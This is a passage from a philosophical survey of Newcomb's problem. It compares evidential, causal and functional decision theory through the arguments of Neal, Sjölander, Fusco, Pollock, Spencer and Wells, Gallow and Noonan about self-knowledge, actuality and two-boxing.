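In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, the agent's state of mind contains W11 and W22 while she is undecided. She takes one box in W11, so under the second condition, supposing that she takes one box leaves her state of mind unchanged. She knows that either she takes both boxes or the opaque box is full, but she doesn't know that it is full. This disjunction is equivalent to the material conditional "if she takes one box, the opaque box is full", which an undecided agent can use to choose one box.

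Once she is certain that she will take both boxes, only W22 is left, and the supposition has to lead to a different state of mind. The first condition requires that state to include a world where she takes one box, but that world could be W11 or W12, so Samet's conditions don't settle whether she would expect to find the million.

Game theory has a similar gap. Samet shows that common knowledge of the players' rationality does not guarantee the outcome they would reach by reasoning backwards from the last move. Alice may know that Bob thinks he would choose sensibly, yet suppose that he would choose foolishly if his turn came. To guarantee the outcome, Samet needs assumptions about what the players suppose would happen at each point in the game, including points they never reach. Likewise, an agent who knows that the predictor is reliable cannot work out from that alone what to suppose about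 the predictor in a world where she acts differently.

Halpern (1999), in *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning*, showed that ordinary logics of knowledge and counterfactuals can express hypothetical knowledge, given some further assumptions, which Samet had thought they could not. They do so by combining an operator for "she knows that" with one for "if A were so, B would be so".

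Other models represent the agent's knowledge and her suppositions separately. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) adds a separate set of counterfactual states. An agent in one of these states can consider ordinary states possible, but no agent ever considers a counterfactual state possible. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) uses a closest-state function like Fourny's to turn a player's probabilities over ordinary states into beliefs about what would happen if she switched strategy. Either approach can represent the agent in front of the boxes, but the modeller still has to decide whether supposing that she takes one box in W22 leads to W11 or W12.

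### What Neal allows the agent to know

Neal sets two conditions on the agent's knowledge. First, she believes she knows everything about the set-up except the prediction. She knows the predictor's accuracy and may know something about its method. Her evidence is strong enough that she ignores the possibility of being mistaken. Seeing the contents of the box would violate this condition.

The second condition is that nothing she knows should change her probability that the prediction is correct, given her act. Neal states it with two kinds of probability. Pr_o belongs to an outside observer who relies on objective information such as the predictor's record, and Pr_s belongs to the agent. C means that the prediction is correct, A1 and A2 are taking one box and two, and B is everything the agent knows that might bear on the matter. The observer's probabilities satisfy

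Pr_o(C | A1) = Pr_o(C | A2) = R

and the agent's must satisfy

Pr_s(C | A1 and B) = Pr_s(C | A2 and B) = R

B can include that the agent hated her decision theory course, or that she has a headache and feels initially inclined to take one box. The observer's equation can be true while the agent's is false, because she may know things about herself that the predictor's overall record doesn't reflect.

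One of Neal's examples illustrates the difference. The predictor sorts people into two groups. Group 1 contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. Group 2 contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in group 2 and for a random 13.9% of group 1. Its forecasts are then correct for 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take two. Suppose the agent knows all these figures.

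| What she knows about her group | Chance of the million if she takes one box | Chance if she takes two |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 23% |
| She is in group 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| She is in group 2 | 100% | 100% |

The observer's figure of 77% is correct in every row. But an agent who knows her group no longer faces Newcomb's problem, even though the predictor has done nothing differently. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, so she should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT.

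The philosophy student who worked out that her box was empty is in the same position as someone who knows her group. Neal considers repairing that story by supposing that the student has just started her degree after a career in military intelligence, and has never heard what her classmates think about the problem. She can no longer deduce that the box is empty. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what such students do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she may think her career makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being able to predict former intelligence officers, so the student might not apply the 99% figure to herself.

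An agent can also learn too much from her own plans. Suppose half the participants use a random device that gives them an 80% chance of taking one box, and the other half use one that gives them a 20% chance. The predictor cannot foresee what the devices will do, but it can tell the two groups apart, so it forecasts each person's more likely choice and is right 80% of the time. An agent who knows that she has chosen the 80% device can deduce that the opaque box is full. The forecast is then certain to be right if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes two. For such cases, Neal suggests a weaker condition that only requires her overall probability of a correct prediction to equal R.

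Neal's original condition is stricter than it needs to be for EDT and CDT to conflict. They disagree whenever the probability of the million is more than 0.1 percentage points higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and the agent knows that she belongs to the smaller of two groups and has fairly definite expectations about how each group behaves. Her probability that the prediction is correct is 76.9% if she takes one box and 28.7% if she takes two. The million is then 76.9% likely given one box and 71.3% likely given two, so the EDT value of one-boxing is still about $55,000 higher.

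### Whether self-knowledge removes the evidence

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) examines an argument from the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey that poses a more general challenge to Neal's second condition. Eells reasoned that whatever allows the predictor to forecast a rational agent's choice must affect that choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows these, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The million is then equally likely whichever act she performs, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

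In discussing a medical version of the problem, Neal replies that people with the same beliefs and desires may follow different decision rules. Eells ruled this out by assuming that everyone involved is rational and therefore follows the correct rule. Neal finds that assumption hard to reconcile with the debate itself, since whichever side is right, many people have been wrong for decades despite thinking carefully. An agent who is still deciding between the rules can learn something from her act that she had not learned from her beliefs and desires, if the predictor can detect which rule she tends to follow.

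### Two probabilities for the same million

An agent who doesn't know her group in Neal's example gives the million a probability of 77% if she takes one box and 23% if she takes two. Only 15% of the population takes one box, so if she considers herself typical, her overall probability for the million is

0.15 × 0.77 + 0.85 × 0.23 = 0.311

All three figures describe the same box and reflect the same state of knowledge. Under EDT, she uses 77% and 23%, so one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000. Under CDT, she uses 31.1% for both acts, so one-boxing is worth $311,000 and two-boxing $312,000.

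EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act because the act will be part of the agent's evidence once she has performed it. It evaluates each option from the point of view she would have after learning that she had chosen it.

CDT uses the unconditional probability because of what it counts as a state of the world. On Lewis's version, as Huttegger explains, each state is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on acts. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, and the other is that one-boxing would yield nothing and two-boxing $1,000. Each hypothesis already includes everything the agent's act can cause. If she also let the act change the probabilities of the hypotheses, she would be treating the money as an effect of the act when the act is only evidence of it.

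Causal theorists can therefore accept all of Neal's second condition. They agree that one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, but they don't count that evidence as a reason to one-box.

The two kinds of probability still constrain each other. By the laws of probability, the unconditional probability p is an average of the two conditional ones:

p = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − R)

With a 90% accurate predictor, p must therefore lie between 10% and 90%. Like the philosophy student, an agent who puts p at 1% knows something that makes at least one of her conditional probabilities differ from what Neal requires. CDT still recommends taking both boxes when p is 1%, but EDT may then recommend this too.

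### Sjölander's equations

Sjölander complains that writers on decision theory call probabilities subjective without separating them formally from objective ones. His structural equation model makes the separation explicit. Besides the agent's act A and the prediction Y, it contains her decision theory D, her subjective model of the situation M, and her other traits G, such as age and education. G influences D and M, and the prediction depends on G and D. The act depends on D, M and G. The payoff is

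U = $1,000 × A + $1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

where A is 1 if she takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects two and 0 if it expects one. The act has no influence on the prediction, and the prediction has none on the act, because she doesn't know what the predictor forecast.

Each agent corresponds to one complete set of background values, which Sjölander writes as ε. These values determine everything else in the model, including what is in the agent's box. Her ignorance is a feature of M, which is only her representation of the situation. The model can therefore include a definite actual world without giving her knowledge of it.

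Sjölander's definitions of EDT and CDT take less account of what an agent knows about herself, because both use her estimates of averages across the whole population. If Neal's agent learned that she was in group 2, she would know for certain that the million was there, but an accurate population average would still give it a 77% chance if she took one box.

Sjölander's proposal, personal decision theory, replaces the population average with the agent's expectation of what she in particular would get from each act. On this theory, she should take both boxes. But if her model of herself is fully correct, as Sjölander assumes when he compares the theories, she knows exactly what she would get from each act and can infer the contents of the opaque box, which Newcomb's problem does not allow her to know.

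He adds that for an individual there is little point in distinguishing causal from evidential value, because an act has the same result whether she chooses it or an outsider imposes it. This is true of the act she actually performs, but her background values rule out the other act, so the other act's causal value is defined and its evidential value is not.

An agent who knows every arrow in a causal diagram also needs a reason to imagine changing one part of it rather than another. The forum post *Decision theory* compares several choices of what to change. If she imagines setting her action directly, as in CDT, she takes both boxes. If she imagines setting her "innards", the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions, the prediction changes too, because the predictor examined that circuitry, and so she takes one box.

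### Can she have a probability for her own act?

Most of these calculations have used a, the probability that the agent will take one box. In economists' standard theory, the agent has probabilities for states of the world but not for her own acts. EDT and CDT, as Huttegger presents them, both allow probabilities for acts. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent cannot have probabilities for the options she is currently deliberating about.

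One of their arguments concerns betting. The price someone will pay for a bet on an event usually shows how probable she thinks the event is. Suppose a two-boxer can buy a ticket that pays $2,000 if she takes only the opaque box. Taking only that box means giving up the $1,000 in the other, so she would pay up to $1,000 for the ticket and then take one box. That price would normally indicate a probability of 50%. But if the ticket paid only $2, she would still take both boxes, so she would pay nothing for it, which would indicate a probability of zero. The prices reflect how each ticket would change her reasons for acting, not how likely she thought she was to take one box before the offer.

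The philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reject the conclusion that she has no such probability. The example shows that bets are a poor way to measure the probability, because offering her a bet changes what she will do. Similarly, a thermometer that heats a small drop of water gives a false reading, even though the drop had a temperature before anyone measured it.

Levi also argued that telling an agent to choose rationally would be empty advice if she were certain that she would do so and could work out which option is rational. She would then give every other act probability zero. Levi held that an act is an option for her only if, for all she knows, she might perform it, so the rational act would be her only option.

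James Joyce replies that beliefs about one's own choices differ from other predictions because an agent can make them true by making up her mind. She may therefore hold them without prior evidence, and she can revise them as she deliberates. This explains how she can assign a probability to an act while still regarding the choice as open. It is less helpful once she is certain, which is when Levi's problem arises.

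Levi and Spohn also considered such probabilities useless, since an agent decides by comparing her options, not by forecasting which one she will pick. Under CDT, she can ignore these probabilities when choosing between one box and two, because two-boxing is $1,000 ahead whatever value p has, but she needs them in cases like Fusco's, where the better town to visit depends on which one she expects to visit.

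If an agent has no probability for her act, she can't have a precise probability for the contents of the box either, as long as she keeps both conditional probabilities. With a 90% accurate predictor, for example, an agent who gives the million a 50% chance is committed, by the averaging formula, to a 50% chance of taking one box. An agent without probabilities for her acts would have one set of probabilities for W11 and W12 on the assumption that she takes one box, and another for W21 and W22 on the assumption that she takes two, rather than a single set for all four worlds.

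Both sides could still argue for their usual answers. An evidential theorist could treat the conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from the probability of the act. A causal theorist could point out that two-boxing is better whether the box is full or empty.

If she does have a probability for her act, it can change as she deliberates. Huttegger describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which she becomes increasingly confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher EDT value. If the million stays 90% likely given that she takes one box and 10% likely given that she takes two, she almost always ends up certain that she will take one. Skyrms also considers an agent who learns more about her own beliefs and desires as she becomes surer of her choice, as Eells and Jeffrey proposed. The gap between the two conditional probabilities then shrinks to zero as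 she approaches certainty.

This agent need not end up taking both boxes. If she starts out undecided, the gap is large and she leans towards one box. As she becomes more confident that she will take one box, the gap narrows to 0.1 percentage points, where the two acts have equal EDT value. She stops there, nearly certain of taking one box.

Huttegger argues that in some plausible models of deliberation the agent would go on to take both boxes, and that EDT and CDT conflict only for agents who expect not to be fully effective in acting. But Neal's second condition requires the gap to stay at 80 percentage points when the predictor is 90% accurate, so an agent who closes the gap by learning about herself no longer faces Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it.

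## Whether two-boxing follows from knowing what is actual

A two-boxer who appeals to the actual world does not ask the agent to find out more about herself. He only reminds her that she is in the actual world, where the opaque box already holds a definite sum. That reminder could add any of three things to what she knows:

- The opaque box contains whatever is actually in it.
- The opaque box actually contains $1,000,000, or it actually contains nothing.
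- She is the real agent and not a copy that the predictor is running.

Being the real agent matters only if the predictor works by running copies, because a copy's choice could then help determine what goes into the box. The other two additions are easy to confuse because the same words can express either. In *Interaction with Actuality*, Mackay (2019) credits the linguist Kai von Fintel with the example "I don't know that I am where I am". Someone who is lost can say this truly, though it sounds absurd. Similarly, the agent knows that the box contains what it contains, but it contains a particular sum, and she doesn't know that it contains that sum.

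### A truth that rules out no world

Stalnaker's method of diagonalization identifies what someone learns from a sentence whose content depends on which world is actual. Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, illustrates it with a family at a flea market. The narrator points at a picture and says "He makes me smile". Her uncle thinks the picture shows Donald Trump and believes she is a fan of his. Her cousin recognises the actor Alec Baldwin making fun of Trump, which he knows she enjoys. Her grandfather thinks it shows Juan Trippe, an aviation pioneer she has no feelings about. Her remark is true if the world is as her uncle or her cousin believes, and false if it is as her grandfather believes. A bystander who trusts her but can't identify the man should therefore rule out only the grandfather's world.

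The table below applies the method to the sentence "the opaque box contains the sum that is actually in it". Each row takes one world as actual, which determines the sum the sentence refers to. The columns show in which worlds the box contains that sum.

| Taken as actual | W11 | W12 | W21 | W22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W11 ($1,000,000) | **true** | false | true | false |
| W12 ($0) | false | **true** | false | true |
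| W21 ($1,000,000) | true | false | **true** | false |
| W22 ($0) | false | true | false | **true** |

On the diagonal, in bold, the world that determines the sum is also the world in which we look inside the box, and every entry is true. The agent can therefore be certain of the sentence without looking, and the sentence rules out none of her four worlds. Fusco says the same of "I have as many Tamagotchi as I actually have", which has probability 1 even for someone who hasn't counted her toys.

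Fusco rejects the idea that an agent who accepts the sentence should update on her row of the table, because this makes unreasonable demands on people who don't know which row is theirs. If W22 is actual, the bottom row amounts to the claim that the box is empty, so the agent would have to become certain that the box is empty merely by accepting a truism.

"The opaque box actually contains $1,000,000" has a different diagonal. It is true in W11 and W21 and false in W12 and W22, so an agent who learned it could rule out W12 and W22. The agent in Newcomb's problem does not have this information when she chooses.

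A two-boxer may answer that the agent doesn't need to know the sum, because she only has to hold fixed what is actual. That phrase is ambiguous too. In Glazier and Krämer (2024), *The Logic of Contingent Actuality*, holding actuality fixed means only that "actually" keeps referring to the same world. The agent can do this without holding the opaque box's contents fixed. If the box is empty, for example, she can still suppose that it contains more than it actually does.

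The agent does need the actual contents for a conditional such as "if I took only the opaque box, it would contain the sum that is actually in it". Mackay discusses an observation by the philosopher Frank Jackson that explains why this conditional is informative. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, things would be different from how they actually are" is true. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, things are different from how they actually are" sounds like nonsense, because things are as they actually are whoever shot Kennedy. On one proposal that Mackay describes, "actually" refers to the supposed world in the conditional with "didn't", but still refers to our world in the one with "hadn't".

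Suppose W22 is actual. The sentence "If I take only the opaque box, it contains the sum that is actually in it" is then true whether the supposition of one-boxing leads to W11 or to W12, because in each world the box contains what it contains in that world. "If I took only the opaque box, it would contain the sum that is actually in it" is true if the supposition leads to W12 and false if it leads to W11. The agent can be sure of the first sentence just by understanding it, but it doesn't support the second. Two-boxers need the second, which is the causal theorists' claim that the contents would stay the same.

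Describing a payoff as "whatever is actually there" can also mislead. In the two-envelope paradox, which Fusco takes from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other and someone picks one at random. She calls the amount in her envelope M and reasons that the other is equally likely to contain 2M or half of M, so switching is worth 1.25M on average. By the same reasoning, she should then switch back. Her error is to treat M as the same sum in both cases. If the smaller amount is x, M is x when she holds the lesser envelope and 2x when she holds the greater, so keeping and switching are both worth 1.5x on average.

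The two-boxer's comparison can be written similarly. If S is the sum actually in the opaque box, one-boxing yields S and two-boxing yields S + $1,000. Causal theorists avoid the envelope mistake because they compare the acts separately for each value of S. But a one-boxer can point out that, with a 90% accurate predictor, S averages $900,000 among people who take one box and $100,000 among people who take both. Fusco's corrected formula for expected utility doesn't settle whether this difference matters, because it weights each state by the agent's unconditional probability, as CDT does, while an evidential theorist would instead use the probability given the act.

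### When the agent can see the sum

If both boxes were transparent, the agent would know the actual sum. Schwarz calls it standard lore among decision theorists that she should then take both, because she is guaranteed $1,000 more than if she takes one. Neal suspects that not quite all of them agree. The best-known dissenters are Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory recommends leaving the visible $1,000.

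They judge a way of choosing by how well the people who use it fare. Schwarz replies that the result depends on which people one compares. Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate about people who would take one box whatever they saw and about people who would take both.

| | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Sees $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Sees an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average over everyone | $990,000 | $11,000 |

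Two-boxers do $1,000 better than one-boxers both among people who see a million and among people who see an empty box. They do $979,000 worse on average because they mostly see empty boxes. Schwarz grants that an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should use the overall average, at least where it reflects the agent's own dispositions, but he denies that someone who can already see what is in the box should use it.

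Schwarz's parallel is a man who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz finds this insane, since the man has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. He also notes that an engineer could get much the same benefit by building an agent that follows CDT but cares about more than money. For example, a man too proud to give in to blackmail would refuse on causal grounds, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave him alone.

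Seeing what is in the boxes also affects which counterfactual sounds right. When the opaque box is open and empty, Schwarz thinks the natural answer to "what would you get if you took only that one?" is an empty box. He accepts that a backtracking answer can also be available when the predictor is highly reliable, but the ordinary answer is much more prominent when the predictor is less reliable.

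The transparent version can make a correct prediction impossible. In the standard problem, the agent can't see inside the opaque box, so her choice cannot depend on its contents. Once she can see them, she can respond one way to a full box and another way to an empty one.

| If she sees $1,000,000 | If she sees nothing | Which prediction would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | one-boxing |
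| both boxes | both boxes | two-boxing |
| one box | both boxes | either |
| both boxes | one box | neither |

If the predictor forecasts that the agent in the bottom row will one-box, it fills the box and she takes both. If it forecasts that she will two-box, it leaves the box empty and she takes only that box. Every forecast about her is therefore wrong, so an infallible predictor could not include her among its subjects. One way to repair the rules is to have the predictor forecast only what an agent would do on seeing $1,000,000, and fill the box if it forecasts one-boxing. A correct forecast is then possible for all four kinds of agent. The agent in the bottom row finds the box empty, takes only that box, and gets nothing.

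### From learning the sum to not knowing it

A two-boxer could argue that the agent doesn't have to learn how much is in the opaque box. She already knows that she would take both boxes whether she saw a million in it or nothing, so she should take both now.

The philosopher John Pollock supports this step with a story in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), which Neal discusses. The agent discovers that the predictor relies on a gene. One variant goes with one-boxing and a full box, the other with two-boxing and an empty one. A genetic test would show which variant she has, and so what the box contains. The test is free in one version and costs $500 in another. Pollock considers it uncontroversial that she should take both boxes whichever result she gets. He concludes that she should take both even without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be a waste.

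Neal adds that such an offer must be rare and come after the prediction, or it would distort the record on which the predictor relies. He also rejects Pollock's claim that, if the two variants are equally common, well-informed people who take both boxes will receive $501,000 on average. People who know that would not expect an empty box when they take both, so they would not be facing Newcomb's problem.

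In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed replies that the agent faces different problems before and after the test. Before the test, she regards her choice as a symptom of what is in the box, and afterwards she does not. It can therefore be rational for her to take one box before the test even though she would take both after any result. Ahmed allows that this would be wrong if a change in what her acts indicate made a practical difference only when her knowledge of what they cause also changed. But he says that assuming this would beg the question against EDT.

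Both sides can agree that, with a 90% accurate predictor, the million is 80 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing before the test, and equally likely given either act afterwards. They disagree about whether the 80-point difference was ever a reason to take one box. Pollock's story can't settle that, because a one-boxer can accept both of its verdicts about informed agents without committing to any verdict about the uninformed one.

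Neal raises a different difficulty. He imagines a lesion that causes cancer and also influences which decision rule people follow, so that smoking is evidence of cancer without causing it. EDT seems to recommend paying for a test and then smoking whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. The figures for Newcomb's problem are similar if the agent is nearly certain that she will take one box without a test. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and she is unexpectedly offered a $500 test, where the offer itself tells her nothing about her gene. She then thinks the million is there with a probability of about 90%.

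| What she does | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box untested | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Takes both boxes untested | $101,000 | $901,000 |
| Pays for the test, then takes both | $900,500 | $900,500 |

Under EDT she should pay $500 for a test result that won't affect which boxes she takes. If she had been undecided, she would have given the million only a 50% chance. Testing would then be worth $500,500 under EDT, far less than taking one box untested, and she should refuse the test even if it were free. Ahmed could say that the $500 does get her something, since after the test her taking both boxes is no longer bad news. But someone who cares only about money should be uncomfortable paying for that.

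Neal thinks one-boxers resist Pollock's conclusion partly because a single gene is such an unrealistic way to predict choices. He prefers the example of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in diet, religion, reading and bowling scores, any of which might help a predictor. The agent can't identify the common causes of her choice and the forecast, but Neal thinks she doesn't need to, because taking both boxes is best whatever they are. This relies on the sure-thing principle, under which someone who prefers one option in every possible state should also prefer it when she doesn't know the state. Neal cites evidence from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that people sometimes depart from this principle under uncertainty. That may explain why some people take one box, but it can't show that they are mistaken.

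### Causal dominance

Spencer and Wells use an example in *Why Take Both Boxes?* to show that the sure-thing principle needs a restriction. An extortionist in a car park promises to protect a moviegoer's windscreen for $10 and to smash it if she refuses. Whether she comes back to a broken or an unbroken windscreen, she would rather not have paid. Yet she should pay, because paying prevents the damage and replacing the windscreen costs $1,000.

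The restriction is that the agent must know that her choice has no influence on which state obtains. One option causally dominates another if it is better in every state of that kind. The standard argument for two-boxing then has two premises:

1. It is never rational to choose a causally dominated option.
2. Taking both boxes causally dominates taking one, because it is $1,000 better whether the box is full or empty, and the agent knows that she can't influence which it is.

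Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think the first premise is false. In The Frustrater, one of their counterexamples to CDT, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has divided $100 between the boxes according to a forecast of her choice.

| Forecast | Box A | Box B | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes A | $0 | $100 | $40 |
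| She takes B | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| She takes the envelope | $50 | $50 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells say that she is rationally required to take the envelope, because she can expect whichever box she takes to be empty. CDT can never recommend the envelope. Whatever probabilities she gives the three forecasts, the CDT values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more.

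The same structure can arise without an unusual predictor. A commuter can go home by ferry or by either of two highways. She knows that today one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which. She believes that other commuters think as she does, so whichever highway she picks will probably be the congested one. Taking the ferry seems sensible even though she knows that one of the highways would be faster.

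The Frustrater also limits what the agent can infer from what she would do with more information. If she learned how the money was divided, she would never take the envelope, since one of the boxes always holds at least $50, but taking the envelope can still be the right choice for her now. Pollock's step from the informed agent to the uninformed one avoids this objection because in Newcomb's problem the same option, taking both boxes, is best whatever she learns, while in The Frustrater the better box depends on the forecast.

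Spencer and Wells therefore need another case to refute the premise about dominance. In The Semi-Frustrater, the agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of the same colour. The predictor has put $100 in the box whose button it expects her not to press, and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor has scanned only half of her brain, and it is 90% accurate about right-handed presses and no better than chance about left-handed ones.

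For each button, using the right hand causally dominates using the left, because it pays $5 more wherever the $100 is. But agents who use their right hand can expect only $15 (a 10% chance of $100, plus the $5), while those who use their left can expect $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use her left hand, even though that option is dominated.

One-boxers may think this concedes their case, since people who choose the dominated option end up richer in both problems. Like other two-boxers, Spencer and Wells reply that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are richer because of the money in the room, not because of their choice. In The Semi-Frustrater, however, everyone chooses in a room that contains exactly $105, so the money in the room can't explain why right-handers end up poorer.

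The comparison of rooms won't persuade a one-boxer who thinks the agent should care which room her choice indicates. But it explains why a two-boxer can judge the two problems differently. Two-boxers still need a premise, though one weaker than causal dominance.

### The argument from actual value

Spencer and Wells replace causal dominance with a principle about actual value. An option's actual value is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. Agents often can't know which option has the most actual value. In one of Spencer and Wells's examples, an agent chooses one of three boxes. The middle box contains $9, and the left and right boxes contain $0 and $10 in an order she doesn't know. The $10 box has the most actual value, but she should take the $9 because she doesn't know which box contains the $10.

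An agent may know which option is best and still not be justified in taking it. Suppose she must choose one of four boxes in a row. The two in the middle are transparent and contain $9 each. The two at the ends are opaque, and one contains $10 while the other is empty. A reliable predictor predicted which side she would choose from and put the $10 at the opposite end. She believes that she will take the $9 on the left, so she can work out that the $10 is at the far right. But if she decided to take that box, she would have to conclude that the predictor had foreseen it and put the $10 at the far left. Spencer and Wells think she should still take one of the $9 boxes, because she would no longer know where the $10 is if she decided to act on that knowledge.

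Their principle therefore requires stable knowledge. An agent has it when she can know that an option is best and could still know this on the assumption that she chooses it. They argue:

1. If an agent is stably in a position to know that one option has the most actual value, she is rationally required to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, she is stably in a position to know this about taking both boxes.
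3. She is therefore rationally required to take both.

The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether the actual value of two-boxing is $1,000 or $1,001,000, but she knows that it is $1,000 more than the actual value of one-boxing. She would still know this after deciding to take both boxes. The Frustrater and The Semi-Frustrater don't threaten the first premise, because in those cases there is no option that the agent can decide on while still knowing that it is best.

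Spencer and Wells call the second premise uncontroversial, but it is uncontroversial only because they define actual value by counterfactuals that don't backtrack. Someone who accepts Horgan's reading will agree that two-boxing has more actual value under that definition, but will doubt that this is the quantity an agent should care about.

They anticipate this and argue that one-boxers have no plausible alternative. Ahmed suggested to them the best candidate they know of, which they call e-actual value. To calculate it, the agent receives every fact that her choice is not evidence about and then applies EDT. Her choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains, so she does not receive that fact, and one-boxing has the higher e-actual value.

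Spencer and Wells object that e-actual value gives strange results in other cases. If box A in The Frustrater contains the $100, taking A clearly seems to be the best thing the agent could do, whether or not she knows it. But e-actual value favours the envelope. Ahmed might accept that verdict, since it resembles the one he accepts about Newcomb's problem.

The case of three boxes containing $0, $9 and $10 is harder for him. If the agent thinks her choices give no evidence about where the $10 is, she receives its location, and the $10 box has the most e-actual value. If she considers herself even slightly intuitive, her choice becomes weak evidence about the location. She then no longer receives that fact, and the $9 box comes out best. A tiny correlation shouldn't make so large a difference to which option is objectively best.

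Causal theorists have also disputed the first premise. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, calls it a platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose her best option. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, denies this, using the case of Casey, who must take envelope c or envelope d. If his fairy godmother predicted he would take c, she put $1 in c and nothing in d. If she predicted he would take d, she put a much larger sum, say $100, in d and nothing in c. Casey is certain that she predicted correctly.

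Suppose Casey is 99% confident that he will take c, has excellent evidence for this, and does take it. Gallow argues that Casey can then know that he will take c, and therefore that c contains $1 and d contains nothing. But the CDT value of c is 0.99 × $1 = $0.99, and that of d is 0.01 × $100 = $1. CDT therefore forbids the option that Casey knows is best. Gallow compares this to buying insurance while knowing that you won't need it, which can be sensible because knowledge leaves some chance of error.

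Casey's knowledge is also stable, because deciding to take c would only confirm it. If Gallow is right, the premise about actual value requires c while CDT requires d. Spencer holds, in reply to a different objection, that nobody can know that one option is better than another while the other has the higher expected value, which would mean that Casey doesn't know that c is better. Gallow answers with an example about height. Someone may know that Grant, who is six feet tall, is taller than Emilia, who is almost certainly five feet tall, even though a minute chance that a growth ray has made Emilia thousands of feet tall could give her the greater expected height.

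Two-boxers can avoid this dispute by appealing to certainty instead of knowledge. Casey is not certain that c is better, but the agent in Newcomb's problem can be certain that both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque one, since this is true in every world on her list.

### Aiming to get more than one would have got

In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Harold Noonan questions whether the agent has any reason to care that two-boxing has more actual value in this sense. He requires a counterfactual aim to lead to a plainer one, and he applies this requirement to people who have already decided. A committed one-boxer can say that he is aiming for a million dollars and expects to get it. He can't regard two-boxing as a way to get it, because he still thinks that if he takes both boxes he will most likely get $1,000.

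A committed two-boxer has no corresponding answer. She expects $1,000 and admits that she will most likely get a million if she takes one box. So she can't say that she is aiming for as much money as possible, or even for at least $1,000. She can only say that she is aiming for more than she would have got by one-boxing. Noonan contrasts her with David Hume's farmer, who refuses to help with his neighbour's harvest because he is sure that the neighbour won't help him in return. The farmer can say that he wants a day of leisure, and he can explain this aim without a counterfactual.

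A two-boxer might appeal to a simple aim of her own, such as leaving no money in the room, which taking both boxes achieves and taking one doesn't. But an agent who cares only about how much she receives has no interest in emptying the room for its own sake. She objects to leaving the $1,000 behind because she would have had it if she had taken both boxes, so her reason still depends on a counterfactual.

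Noonan's principle gives a different result once the agent can see the money. If she sees an empty box, her aim of getting more than she would by one-boxing becomes the aim of getting more than nothing. If she sees a million dollars, it becomes the aim of getting more than $1,000,000. In both cases, only two-boxing achieves her aim. When the box is closed, a committed two-boxer also believes that it is empty, but she would give up this belief if she learned that she had taken one box, whereas she would keep a belief based on sight.

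Noonan therefore asks the same question as Spencer and Wells, whether what the agent knows would survive a choice, but he asks it about a different belief. Her belief that the opaque box is empty would not survive her taking only that box, while her belief that both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box would survive either choice. Spencer and Wells think this second belief is enough to justify two-boxing. Noonan requires a belief about how much she will get, but his principle is no more obvious than theirs, since people often regret leaving money behind without first estimating how much they have.

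### What each side needs besides settled contents

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the box already has definite contents. To conclude that she should take both boxes, an agent also needs the counterfactual claim that the box would contain the same sum if she chose differently, and the claim that she should prefer the act that would leave her with more money on that supposition. The counterfactual isn't enough by itself, because Noonan's one-boxer can grant that, on a non-backtracking reading, he would have received $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and still decline to choose on that basis.

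An evidential one-boxer must claim that the evidence her act gives about a settled fact counts as a reason for or against the act, as long as she doesn't know the fact. That condition lets her take one box when the boxes are closed and both when they are open, but it also exposes her to Neal's complaint about the $500 test. A one-boxer who relies on backtracking counterfactuals must show that these are the right counterfactuals to decide by. If she wants to take both boxes when they are open, she must also stop backtracking over facts she has learned.

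Yudkowsky and Soares need a stronger claim, because they would leave the $1,000 even if they could see the million and knew it was actually there. They must hold that an agent should evaluate her choice by supposing that her decision function has a different output, and that this supposition can override what she sees.

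## Predictions made by running a copy of the agent

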